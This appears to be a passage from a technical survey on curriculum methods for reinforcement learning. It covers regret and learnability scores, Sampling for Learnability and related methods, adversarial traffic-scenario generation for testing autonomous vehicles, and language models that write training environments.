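*LearnAlign* (2025) uses $p(1-p)$ to choose training problems for language models, where an answer is also either right or wrong.

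### What the regret estimates select

Rutherford and colleagues did most of their analysis in JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot has to reach a goal on a map 11 metres square without hitting walls. The robot receives the direction of the goal but senses obstacles only within six metres. They took the best student trained with PLR and maximum Monte Carlo, and collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. They ran the student on these levels again and calculated each score.

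Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as half-solved ones. The level buffers had the same problem. The next table shows averages over training for three students per method.

| Levels | Success rate | Learnability |
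|---|---|---|
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL buffer, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| Random levels | 69% | 0.01 |
| Levels chosen by learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly better than random levels. The students had nearly mastered most of the stored levels.

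Rutherford and colleagues suspect the student's predictions are the cause. A robot that sees only its surroundings can't predict its return well, and both scores depend on that prediction. Suppose three solvable levels look alike at the start. The student always solves level A, solves B half the time and never solves C. A success gives a return of 0.9 and a failure gives 0. Since the student can't tell the levels apart, its best prediction for all three is the average return, 0.45. The scores below use only this first prediction.

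| Level | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.9 | 0 | −0.45 |

Positive value loss ranks the levels in the reverse order of their regret. Every success on A beats the prediction, so A keeps a high score even though the student has nothing left to learn there. More training wouldn't correct the ranking as long as the levels look alike.

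The experiment compared the scores with success rates rather than true regret. But on solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, so a score that rises with success favors levels with low regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites this finding as the reason for adopting learnability. However, when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tried both scores in ATLAS, maximum Monte Carlo produced much better students than positive value loss, though positive value loss may only have needed different settings.

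### Sampling for Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built on this analysis to develop Sampling for Learnability (SFL), a simpler method than PLR. In JaxNav with one robot, it works as follows.

1. A random generator produces 5,000 levels.
2. The student plays each level for 2,000 time steps without training.
3. SFL takes the share of successful episodes as $p$, calculates $p(1-p)$, and keeps the 100 levels with the highest values.
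4. For the next 50 updates, the student trains on levels drawn at random from these 100.
5. SFL replaces all 100 levels by starting again at step 1.

In the maze, SFL tries 25,000 levels, keeps 1,000, and mixes them equally with new random levels during training.

A few episodes give only a rough estimate of $p$. If the student gets four attempts at a level it solves 10% of the time, there is a 66% chance that it fails all four and the level scores zero. SFL can miss such levels and still work because it needs only a small share of the levels it tries.

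The extra episodes take little time when the simulator runs thousands of levels at once on a graphics processor. In the maze, choosing levels took 2.2 seconds of a 38-second round. A JaxNav run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for robust PLR. On a slow simulator, or a physical robot, step 2 could take far longer than the training itself.

### Testing students on their worst levels

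Researchers usually test these methods on a few human-designed levels. Rutherford and colleagues object that these levels are arbitrary and don't test the claim that a student can cope with the worst solvable case. They instead measure conditional value at risk, the same average over the worst cases that RARL was meant to improve.

They generate 10,000 random levels, discarding unsolvable ones, and run the student ten times on each. They find the $\alpha$% of levels with the lowest success rates, run the student on those levels again, and report only the new results. The second round removes the effect of bad luck in the first. A student that solves every level 90% of the time would still fail some levels four or five times out of ten by chance. Its success rate on its worst 1% of levels would be about 58% in the first round and about 90% in the second.

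The test measures each agent on the levels where it does worst, so it also suits an agent that has finished training. But it finds those levels by random sampling, so an agent that fails on one level in a million would probably pass. It also requires a way to tell which levels are solvable. In a maze, searching for a path from start to goal is enough, but many tasks have no such check.

The researchers ran the comparison in four domains.

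- **JaxNav with one robot.** All methods had similar average success over the 10,000 levels. SFL did better than domain randomization, PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels, over a wide range of $\alpha$, and on human-designed maps.
- **JaxNav with four robots.** SFL beat every other method on both human-designed and random maps. PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization.
- **The maze.** Most methods did about equally well on the human-designed mazes, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst random ones. With at most 30 blocks instead of 60, this lead disappeared.
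- **XLand-Minigrid.** Here each level also has its own rules and goal, drawn from a set of three million. SFL beat PLR and domain randomization on both the worst-case test and average return.

SFL's lead is unlikely to come from better tuning, since in JaxNav the researchers used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. When they swapped the methods' scores, PLR and ACCEL improved with learnability, and SFL got worse with positive value loss. The score therefore explains at least part of SFL's lead.

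The worst-case results depend on the level generator. The test levels come from the same kind of random generator that supplies SFL's training levels, so they don't show how a student would handle types of levels the generator rarely produces.

### Whether regret itself is at fault

PLR and ACCEL may perform poorly because regret is the wrong objective, or only because they estimate it badly. Rutherford and colleagues tested this in single-robot JaxNav by having SFL sample only solvable levels and score them by $1-p$, which is close to true regret in a pass-or-fail task. This was the only method to match standard SFL on both the worst levels and the human-designed maps.

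This is good evidence for the theory behind regret, but it required knowing which levels are solvable, and developers often don't know that. Without the restriction to solvable levels, the same score performed poorly, because impossible levels also have $p = 0$ and so received the highest scores.

A practical version sets the score to zero when the student has never solved the level and otherwise lowers it as $p$ rises. This did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A cruder score, which gives all levels with $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 the same value, did worse than learnability but still beat PLR in both domains. Much of SFL's advantage therefore seems to come from excluding levels that the student always or never solves, and the exact shape of the formula matters less. In JaxNav, a curve that peaks at $p = 0.6$ did slightly better than the standard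 one.

### Where learnability fails

Learnability is a good guide only if inconsistent results mean the student can improve, which may be false if the task involves chance. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and the agent can't tell which and has time to open only one. The best possible policy succeeds half the time, so it has zero regret, but its learnability is 0.25, the maximum. Rutherford and colleagues limit SFL to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, and suggest that the variance of returns could replace $p(1-p)$ in other tasks.

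Prioritizing levels by learnability also gives no minimax guarantee. In the five-maze example at the start, policy P always solves the three easy mazes and never solves the hard one. Learnability is therefore zero in every maze, while P's regret in the hard maze is 0.7. A student can fail a solvable level indefinitely without that level's score rising. Training on the hard maze might not help P much, but a tester looking for failures in a finished agent would want to find it, and should rank solvable levels by $1-p$ instead.

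This may matter for training in mazes with a key and a locked door, where Mead and colleagues found that SFL performed poorly. They suggest that the final outcome of an episode gives too little information when a few levels need a much more complex policy than the rest. SFL also has to find those levels by random sampling.

### Repairing the regret estimate

The most direct way to estimate regret is to train a separate policy on each level until it is close to optimal. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FARR, which does this, and points out that a developer with limited computing power must choose between accurate estimates and many levels. The paper also trains a classifier to predict which levels are feasible, as a substitute for the knowledge of solvability that made $1-p$ work in JaxNav.

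Mead and colleagues keep the student's predictions but use them differently. They object that positive value loss leaves out the cases where the student does worse than it predicted, which is what usually happens on a difficult level. Their score, maximised negative advantage, is high when the student seemed to be in a good position and then wasted it. At each step, it takes the highest return the student predicted from that point on, including rewards already collected, and subtracts the return the student actually got.

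Suppose the student predicts returns of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 over three steps and then fails. With a look-ahead to the end of the episode, the shortfalls are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3, and the score is their average, 0.57. Positive value loss would be zero. The full method averages over shorter and longer look-aheads, because a prediction of 0.7 may be too optimistic. For the same reason, the method gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved, so it can't find solvable levels that are still entirely beyond the student.

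In the standard maze, the new score improved both PLR and ACCEL over eight runs. In the mazes with a key, PLR did extremely poorly with either of the old scores, but with the new score it outperformed every other method without a trained generator.

Mead and colleagues also built such a generator, DEGen, which creates each part of a maze only when the student is about to see it. The generator then receives a reward for each part instead of one for the whole maze, which eases one of the difficulties that limited PAIRED. DEGen roughly matched PLR and ACCEL in the standard maze. It outperformed them in the mazes with a key, and its lead grew when the training mazes measured 17 by 17 or 21 by 21 tiles instead of 13 by 13. But DEGen takes about four times as long to train, and the comparison gave every method the same number of student updates, not the same computing time.

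*TRACED* adds two terms to positive value loss. The first is the average error on a level of a second network that learns to predict what the student will observe next. A larger error raises the level's score. The second term, co-learnability, measures how much the estimated difficulty of the levels in the next round fell after the student trained on the level being scored. In 12 test mazes, TRACED's mean success rate after 10,000 updates was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and TRACED used 6% more computing time.

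Theory supports the prediction error less strongly than these results do. *TRACED* proves that the error sets an upper limit on one component of regret, so a small error rules out a large value for that component. A large error doesn't show that regret is high, because it may only mean that the level is unfamiliar, as with the novelty score in CENIE. It is also hard to tell how much the prediction error and co-learnability each contribute. In the mazes, the full method solved 70% of trials, compared with 60% without the prediction error and 50% without co-learnability. With the walker, removing the prediction error did more harm than removing co-learnability. Each version was tested with only five students, so the margins of error are wide in both environments.

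### Scoring by the change in the student, or by nothing at all

Instead of estimating regret, *PACE* measures how much a level changes the student. The student plays a new level, and the algorithm makes a trial update to a copy of its weights. If the weights move from $\theta_{\text{old}}$ to $\theta_{\text{new}}$ with step size $\alpha$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2.$$

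For a small step along the gradient, this is approximately the improvement in the student's expected return on that level. In a pass-or-fail task, the gradient is learnability times the difference between successful and failed attempts, so the score also reflects that difference, which learnability ignores. It needs only one round of play per level, with no separate estimate of $p$. But a real update comes from a few episodes, so it doesn't follow the true gradient exactly, and a lucky or unlucky episode can move the weights a long way without improving the student.

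After 30,000 updates, PACE students averaged 83% in 12 test mazes, compared with 70% for PLR and 65% for ACCEL. In mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, they reached 72%. In Craftax, a long survival game, their average reward was 31.2. Domain randomization came second with 27.7, ahead of ACCEL and both versions of PLR, which is another sign that choosing levels by the usual scores can work worse than choosing them at random.

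The size of PACE's lead is uncertain because its developers used the test levels in both domains to choose their settings. ACCEL's 65% is far below the 90% that Parker-Holder and colleagues reported for the same kind of test, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, focus more on the order of the student's levels. Their method, PATH, treats the level space as a network of routes from easy levels to hard ones, where each step adds a few blocks to a maze or raises one of the walker's terrain settings. The student follows many random routes at once. It moves to the next level on a route only when its average return passes a threshold, and abandons the route after a set number of failed tries. Later in training, PATH uses positive value loss to decide which parts of the network need more practice.

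In ten human-designed mazes, PATH solved 98% of trials, while ACCEL and PLR solved around 80%. PATH never left its first phase here, so it did this without any estimate of regret or learnability. It did switch to the second phase with the walker, and solved 11% of 1,000 random terrains, compared with 4% for ACCEL. In an ablation on terrain with wide gaps, random routes alone did well early and then stopped improving, so the score seems to have helped after the early gains ended.

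PATH needs a designer who knows which changes make a level harder, much as ACCEL needs one who knows which levels are simple. Neither Liu and Chen nor *PACE* compared their method with SFL, so it is unclear whether either method improves on simply counting how often the student succeeds.

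## Adversarial traffic scenarios for autonomous driving

Tests of self-driving cars also have to deal with impossible levels, because a generator that freely controls the surrounding traffic can crash any car, for instance by steering a truck into one waiting at a red light. Safety testers therefore look for crashes that the tested car could have avoided and in which the other road users behave as real ones sometimes do.

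Driving researchers call a level a scenario. It usually consists of a road map, the starting positions of all the vehicles, and the paths of the other vehicles. Many generators start from a few seconds of recorded traffic and change the path of one or more vehicles.

Avoidability is closely related to regret, since an unavoidable crash has zero regret, like any failure on an impossible level. Plausibility has no counterpart in minimax regret or maximin, because neither rule depends on how often a level occurs. Testers account for this frequency by using a model of how people normally drive.

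Whether a crash counts as avoidable can depend on when the scenario starts. Suppose a car passes a row of parked vans at 15 metres per second, and a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. Braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, the car needs $15^2/(2 \times 7.5) = 15$ metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian even if it reacts instantly. At 10 metres per second, it would stop in under 7 metres. The crash looks unavoidable if the scenario starts when the pedestrian appears, but if it starts a few seconds earlier, the car has time to slow down beside the vans.

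### The most likely path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It treats everything random in the simulator as a disturbance that the search can choose. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation and $E$ is the set of failures, the search looks for

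$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E.$$

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum is largest for the most probable sequence. Suppose a pedestrian could end up in front of the car either by one sudden lunge, with a probability of 1 in 100,000, or by three slightly unusual steps, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The three steps have a combined probability of 1 in 8,000, so they score higher. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can carry out the search if it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$ as its reward at each step and a large penalty when an episode ends without a failure.

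Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018). In their simulation, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing, and the search controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensor readings. They compared deep reinforcement learning with tree search, which explores the most promising branches of a tree of possible event sequences. Reinforcement learning found likelier crashes with fewer simulator runs.

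A crash can be probable even when the car could not have avoided it. Corso and colleagues reported in 2019 that adaptive stress testing tends to find unavoidable failures and to rediscover the same few types. They changed the reward to favour crashes in which the car had driven improperly, and crashes unlike those already found.

The method also doesn't measure how often the car crashes, because it gives the probability of one exact sequence, and the crash rate depends on every sequence that ends in a crash. A car with one fairly likely crash sequence may be safer than a car with thousands of less likely ones.

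### Keeping generated traffic realistic

STRIVE (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022) searches a learned model of normal driving for scenarios in which the tested car crashes. The model, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, turns a short list of numbers for each vehicle into a path. STRIVE adjusts these numbers to make another vehicle collide with the tested car, while a penalty keeps them close to values that are likely under the model. It then holds the other vehicles' paths fixed and searches for a path that would have let the tested car avoid the collision. If it finds one, the scenario is useful for improving the planner, the software that decides how the car moves. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) object that STRIVE gives the tester little control over the kind of scenario it produces.

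KING (Hanselmann and colleagues, 2022) relies on the physics of vehicles instead. It changes the steering and acceleration of the surrounding traffic to bring it closer to the tested car, choosing the changes with gradients calculated through a simple model of how a car moves, called the kinematic bicycle model. The gradients work well enough even though the simulator's own physics is more complicated, and KING produced crashes at a 20% higher rate than searches that didn't use them. Hanselmann and colleagues then had a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the scene solve the scenarios, and trained a driving network on its solutions. The network crashed less often afterwards, including in hand-written scenarios. The physics model rules out impossible movements but doesn't show whether a human driver would make the movements it allows.

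CAT, or closed-loop adversarial training (Zhang and colleagues, 2023), avoids searching for a new path. A network trained to predict traffic proposes a set of likely paths for one nearby vehicle, and CAT picks one by multiplying three probabilities:

$$P(\text{path of other vehicle}) \times P(\text{path of tested car} \mid \text{path of other vehicle}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{both paths}).$$

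The second probability comes from how the tested car has driven recently. For simplicity, suppose the tested car always takes the same path. If the other vehicle continues in its lane, with probability 0.3, the chance of a crash is 0.01. If it cuts in, with probability 0.05, the chance is 0.6, and if it swerves head-on, with probability 0.001, a crash is certain. The products are 0.003, 0.03 and 0.001, so CAT picks the cut-in, without checking whether the tested car could have avoided the crash. The tested car then trains on this scenario, and CAT uses its updated behaviour to pick the next one.

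Recent generators often use noise-removing diffusion models like the one in ADD. A diffusion model trained on recorded traffic produces paths $x$ with probability $q(x)$. Pal and colleagues describe how to steer such a model towards a new distribution,

$$p(x) \propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta \mathcal{E}(x)},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is low for the behaviour that the tester wants and $\beta$ sets how much this matters. Suppose an ordinary lane change is 100 times as likely as a dangerous one, but its $\mathcal{E}$ is higher by 1. At $\beta = 0$, the model produces normal traffic. At $\beta = 4.6$, the two are about equally likely, and at $\beta = 7$, the dangerous one is 11 times as likely as the ordinary one. The tester can therefore make traffic more dangerous without retraining the model, at the price of making it less typical.

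The generator approximates this distribution by nudging the path while it removes the noise. Pal and colleagues use one nudge that makes a vehicle cut in by pulling it towards the centre of the tested car's lane, and another that slows the vehicle down. For intersections, they use a measure of how soon two vehicles will collide. Steering by this measure alone can send a vehicle straight at the tested car and leave the car no time to react, so they aim the vehicle at where the car will be slightly later. If the car drives at 20 metres per second and they aim one second ahead, they aim the other vehicle at a point 20 metres further along the car's path.

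| Method | What it varies | What it optimises | What keeps it realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | Random disturbances at each step | Probability of a sequence that ends in failure | The probability model for the disturbances |
| STRIVE | Inputs to a learned traffic model | Collision with the tested car | Penalty for unlikely inputs |
| KING | Steering and acceleration of traffic | Closeness to the tested car | Kinematic model of a vehicle |
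| CAT | Choice among predicted paths | Joint probability of the paths and a crash | The traffic prediction network |
| Guided diffusion | Noise removal in a learned traffic model | A chosen behaviour, such as cutting in | The probabilities learned from real traffic |

These safeguards can also be combined. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) runs diffusion on compressed sequences of acceleration and turning instead of positions. A vehicle model then converts these actions into paths, as in KING. To save time, the method starts removing noise near a set of predicted paths instead of from pure noise. For dangerous scenarios, it alternates between steering the attacking vehicles to raise the tested car's cost and steering the tested car to lower it. Including the car's attempts to escape makes an unavoidable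 crash less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Attack rates against a car that can't react

Papers on these generators commonly report the attack success rate, the share of scenes in which the generator produces a crash. Researchers often calculate it against a replayed car, which follows its recorded path and speed whatever happens around it. The generator can cause a crash just by sending another vehicle to the right place at the right time, so this method does not test how the car's software would have responded.

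*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares results against a replayed car with results against a learned driver. Its generator, also called KG-ASG, uses a small language model to choose the type of collision and the vehicle that should cause it. Up to two other vehicles may block the tested car's escape routes but must not touch it.

| Method | Success against replayed car | Success against learned driver |
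|---|---|---|
| CAT | 91% | 30% |
| KING | 41% | 19% |
| KG-ASG | 93% | 39% |

Wang and colleagues took the figures for CAT and KING from other papers with the same or a comparable setup, so small differences between methods mean little. The drop is too large to explain this way, and it also appears within KG-ASG, which they ran themselves. The drop can also change how the methods rank. Another method, SEAL, scored 27 points below CAT against the replayed car, but about the same as CAT against the learned driver.

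Wang and colleagues also tested KG-ASG against three controllers that react to traffic. After each failed attempt, the generator adapts to how the car escaped. If the car braked early, the next attempt creates the danger later, leaving less room to brake, and if the car steered away, it blocks the side. The next table shows the success rates over 500 scenes.

| Controller | One attempt | Up to five retries |
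|---|---|---|
| Standard car-following rule | 47% | 55% |
| Cruise controller | 45% | 52% |
| Expert controller | 39% | 53% |

The retries show that some cars that escape the first attack are still vulnerable to a slightly different one. But no step checks whether another driver could have avoided the crash. Since each retry blocks the escape that worked before, the later crashes may include many that no driver could avoid. Before the retries, the expert controller gained the most from being able to react, but it lost most of that lead after them. This could mean that its driving had faults that the first attack didn't expose, or only that the retries left it no way to avoid a crash.

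Tests described as "closed-loop" also differ in when the attacking vehicle can react. In KG-ASG, its path is fixed before each attempt, and the generator responds only between attempts. In Pal and colleagues' simulation, the attacking vehicle replans at every step as the tested car moves. Only the second test is fully closed-loop, because both vehicles react during the scenario.

Enforcing physical limits as well as traffic rules barely lowered KG-ASG's success rate against a replayed car, from 92.6% to 92.4%. The rate of acceleration violations fell from 90% to 13%, though violations of the limit on sideways acceleration remained at 19%. Wang and colleagues don't report the same comparison for cars that react, where an attacker might depend more on extreme manoeuvres.

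### Restricting the generator to solvable scenarios

In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that generators such as CAT harm training by producing crashes the car can't avoid. These crashes teach the car little and may make it overcautious in ordinary traffic. The paper's method, AlignADV, retrains the generator to avoid producing them.

1. For each recorded scene, the generator proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle.
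2. A rule-based expert drives the tested car against each path in simulation. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85% of its route.
3. The researchers pair solvable paths with unsolvable ones from the same scene. If all 32 are unsolvable, they prefer those on which the expert gets further before it fails.
4. They retrain the generator to make the preferred path in each pair more likely. The technique, direct preference optimization, is also common in training language models.

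Retraining cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The paths remained about as dangerous, with the shortest time to collision averaging 0.58 seconds both before and after. This suggests that a generator can leave out unavoidable crashes without making its scenarios much easier.

The percentages are calculated over all 32 proposals for each of the study's 480 scenes, or 15,360 paths, many of them harmless. A search that picks the most dangerous proposal would probably have chosen an unsolvable one more than 4% of the time before the retraining, and might still do so more than 0.13% of the time afterwards.

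Solvable here also means solvable by one particular expert. The expert knows exactly where every other vehicle will go, so it may avoid crashes that a car relying on its sensors could not. But it mostly brakes or accelerates while following its lane, so a crash that only a swerve could prevent counts as unsolvable. Because the researchers retrained the generator to suit this expert, the 99.87% may be lower for any other driver.

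AlignADV also chooses which scenarios the car practises on. A network predicts the car's chance of success in each scenario, so the scenarios don't all have to be run again whenever the car's policy changes. The prediction is based on the car's actions in 149 standard situations and at moments from an earlier attempt at the same scenario, along with estimates of how well those actions will turn out. The predictions were right 73% of the time. In the 10% of cases where the network was most confident of failure, the car failed 88.5% of the time.

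AlignADV samples each scenario in proportion to $1 - \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the predicted chance of success. Mei and colleagues call their approach learnability-guided, but this weight differs from the learnability score $p(1-p)$ because it is highest for scenarios the car always fails. AlignADV therefore depends on its generator to exclude unsolvable scenarios. Rutherford and colleagues' navigation experiments support this combination, since $1-p$ did about as well as learnability once they had removed unsolvable levels.

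Mei and colleagues trained cars on 382 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and tested them on 98 others. The last column gives the training steps needed to bring the crash rate in recorded traffic below 16%.

| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | Not reached |
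| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 950,002 |
| Solvable scenarios, random choice | 14.8% | 33.3% | 692,842 |
| Solvable scenarios, chosen by prediction | 11.8% | 31.4% | 564,274 |

The full method reached the crash-rate threshold in 40.6% fewer steps than CAT. However, the threshold happened to be one that CAT only just reached before training ended, with a final crash rate of 15.95%. The full method took 32% fewer steps than CAT to reach the other target, an average route completion of 75%.

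In recorded traffic, most of the improvement came from choosing scenarios by prediction. Solvable scenarios alone lowered the crash rate by only 1.2 points compared with CAT, which is within the variation between training runs. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the full method than for the claim that unsolvable scenarios were what limited CAT's performance. These research systems are also far from being products, since the best of them still crashed in more than one in nine ordinary scenes.

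### Estimating a crash rate thousands of times faster

A collection of crashes helps engineers find faults, but a company also needs to know how often its car would crash. Importance sampling can estimate that rate from a targeted search. This is difficult in traffic because a drive consists of thousands of decisions by many vehicles, and each decision multiplies the correction weight by another factor.

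In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues train the surrounding vehicles to decide when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, and which one, based on how often human drivers do so. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly here because very few moments in a drive affect whether there is a crash. If a simulated hour contains 36,000 steps and another vehicle could cause a crash at only 50 of them, the algorithm still credits the outcome to all 36,000 decisions, and random variation obscures the useful information from the 50.

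Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps that aren't critical to safety and connects the remaining ones, so the algorithm learns only from the critical steps. The vehicles drive normally the rest of the time, which also keeps the importance weights from multiplying over thousands of unimportant decisions.

Feng and colleagues tested a physical car on a highway track and an urban track while a computer simulated the surrounding traffic and fed it to the car's software. Their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster without biasing the estimated crash rate.

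However, the estimate is unbiased only relative to the model of human driving. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, and such manoeuvres cause most of the car's crashes, the estimated crash rate will be about half the true one. Simulating more miles would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Dangerous manoeuvres are rare in recorded traffic, so the model has the least data on the behaviour that most affects the estimate.

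### Severity, realism and road safety

Phoolari and colleagues describe a recurring conflict in this work between danger and realism. A generator that optimises only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour, but strict limits on realism can prevent it from producing dangerous scenarios. Results from KG-ASG and AlignADV suggest that some limits do little to reduce danger. Wang and colleagues lost about four points of attack success when they enforced both traffic rules and physical limits, and Mei and colleagues removed nearly all unsolvable paths without increasing the time to collision.

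Plausibility is harder to enforce, because real crashes often involve behaviour to which a sensible traffic model would give a very low probability, such as running a red light or drifting off the road. KG-ASG rejects any path that breaks a traffic signal or leaves the drivable area, so it can't test how a car responds to such behaviour. Limits on acceleration are easier to justify, since they exclude only what a vehicle can't do.

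Pal and colleagues use the usual measures of realism, checking that the attacking vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) resemble those of normal driving. However, a vehicle can pass this check while cutting into a gap that no human driver would choose. To find out whether and how often people make such a manoeuvre, a tester needs road data that includes it.

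Pal and colleagues' planners receive the positions of other vehicles directly, so their tests cover planning but not perception. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests driving networks that work from camera images, which are generated to match the simulated traffic. The network first drives through recorded traffic. The method then chooses a dangerous path for one other vehicle based on how the network drove, and runs the scene again.

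Over 500 scenes, the drivinged network UniAD completed 87% with recorded traffic and 40% with the dangerous vehicle. For another network, VAD, the rate fell from 81% to 41%. Both conditions used generated images, so poor image quality alone can't explain the drop. It may still have contributed, because UniAD detected objects only about half as well in generated images as in real ones. A network that detects a car late may manage in calm traffic but fail when another vehicle cuts in. Geng and colleagues didn't check which crashes a better driver could have avoided, so the drop combines the networks' faults with unavoidable crashes.

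Comparisons between two planners in the same scenarios are more reliable than the crash rates themselves, because both planners face the same unrealistic features. These comparisons are useful because they can rank planners differently from tests in normal traffic. Pal and colleagues tested two research planners in 25 scenes with a vehicle that cuts in and brakes. The planner that scored higher in normal traffic scored lower with the attacking vehicle present.

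| Planner | Score, normal | Score, attacked | At-fault crashes, normal | At-fault crashes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing planner | 80 | 67 | 4% | 23% |
| New planner | 85 | 54 | 4% | 26% |

The researchers chose the scenes by hand, and the three-point difference in crashes is less than one scene in 25, so it doesn't show that the new planner crashes more. The difference in overall scores is larger. The recordings also showed that both planners only braked in the cut-in and braking scenarios and never tried to steer around the danger. An engineer can act on this shared weakness without knowing how often such cut-ins happen.

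Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published a stricter procedure for its own cars. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano et al., 2022) describes simulated tests in which another road user creates a conflict that calls for urgent evasive action. Waymo chooses the conflicts from data on human driving, its own test drives and expert knowledge, instead of having an algorithm search for any crash. It then compares the car with a model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the conflict develop. This gives avoidability a practical meaning, because a crash counts against the car if an attentive person without perfect foresight would have prevented it or made it less severe.

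A company can use adversarial traffic scenarios to reject a version of its driving software before it reaches the road. Passing these tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because the scenarios can include only conflicts that somebody recorded or thought of, or that a traffic model can produce. Crash records from actual driving are needed to determine whether the car causes fewer injuries than human drivers on the same roads.

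## Language models as generators of environments and tasks

The generators described so far vary only what a developer has listed in advance. If the list for a maze contains only blocks, a goal and a starting position, no search will produce a locked door. A language model can instead write the environment as a program, so it can add doors, keys and a rule about which key opens which door. The level space then consists of all the programs the model can write.

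A space of programs is much harder to search, because most random changes to a program break it and many programs that run would teach the student nothing. Language models have learned from much human writing about games, tools and tasks, so their proposals should be better than random ones. For example, a model can suggest that a player should get armour before entering a dungeon, without first measuring the student's regret.

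Several systems from around 2024 used this idea. OMNI had a language model pick tasks that people would find interesting, and its successor OMNI-EPIC had the model write whole environments in code. In EnvGen, the model filled in configuration files for a survival game, so it could only use options the developers had provided. Eurekaverse generated terrain for training robots. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* objects that OMNI-EPIC looks for separate interesting challenges instead of a progression. In *COvolve*, Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026) object that Eurekaverse keeps only its latest policy, which may no longer handle earlier environments.

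### Dreaming in Code: levels based on the student's progress

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* introduces DiCode, which trains one student to play Craftax, a game in which the player gathers resources, crafts tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. The language model, Qwen3-235B, can change the map, the player's starting equipment, the strength of the monsters and the conditions for reaching the next floor. It also sets a goal for each level, such as crafting iron armour.

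Training starts with four hand-written levels and then repeats these steps.

1. DiCode picks a parent from its archive of levels. The student must solve the parent at least half the time, and must solve each of its existing offspring less than a quarter of the time. Among the levels that qualify, the chance of selection is proportional to learnability, $p(1-p)$.
2. The language model receives the game's rules, the parent's description, and the student's success rates on the parent and in the full game. It then describes a new level in words.
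3. A second request to the model turns this description into Python code.
4. The student plays the new level briefly, and DiCode discards the code if it crashes.
5. The student trains on a mixture of the full game, new levels and replayed levels. DiCode chooses the replayed levels with PLR's formula, using learnability as the score.

The rule in step 1 sends the model back to levels for which every next step it has tried was too hard. It also stops one successful line of levels from taking over the archive, because a parent no longer qualifies once the student can solve one of its offspring a quarter of the time.

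After 2 billion steps of play, DiCode students averaged a return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds. The best baseline, the same kind of agent trained on the ordinary game with no curriculum, averaged 41.59. PLR, Sampling for Learnability and domain randomization did no better than that baseline. They could only choose among the game's random seeds, which change the terrain but not the equipment, the monsters or the rules.

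| Achievement | DiCode | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Make iron armour | 47% | 15% |
| Reach the second dungeon floor | 32% | 9% |
| Defeat a gnome warrior | 15% | 0% |
| Defeat a gnome archer | 11% | 0% |
| Make a diamond sword | 6% | 3% |

The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the method or used a smaller model.

| Version | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.55 |
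| Random choice of parent | 46.44 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.88 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.38 |
| Model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Model receives no parent and no success rates | 41.12 |

Most of the gain came from being able to change the world, which supports writing levels as code. The last row shows that without feedback from the student, the generated levels were no better than the ordinary game, which is evidence against relying on a model's general sense of what is worth trying.

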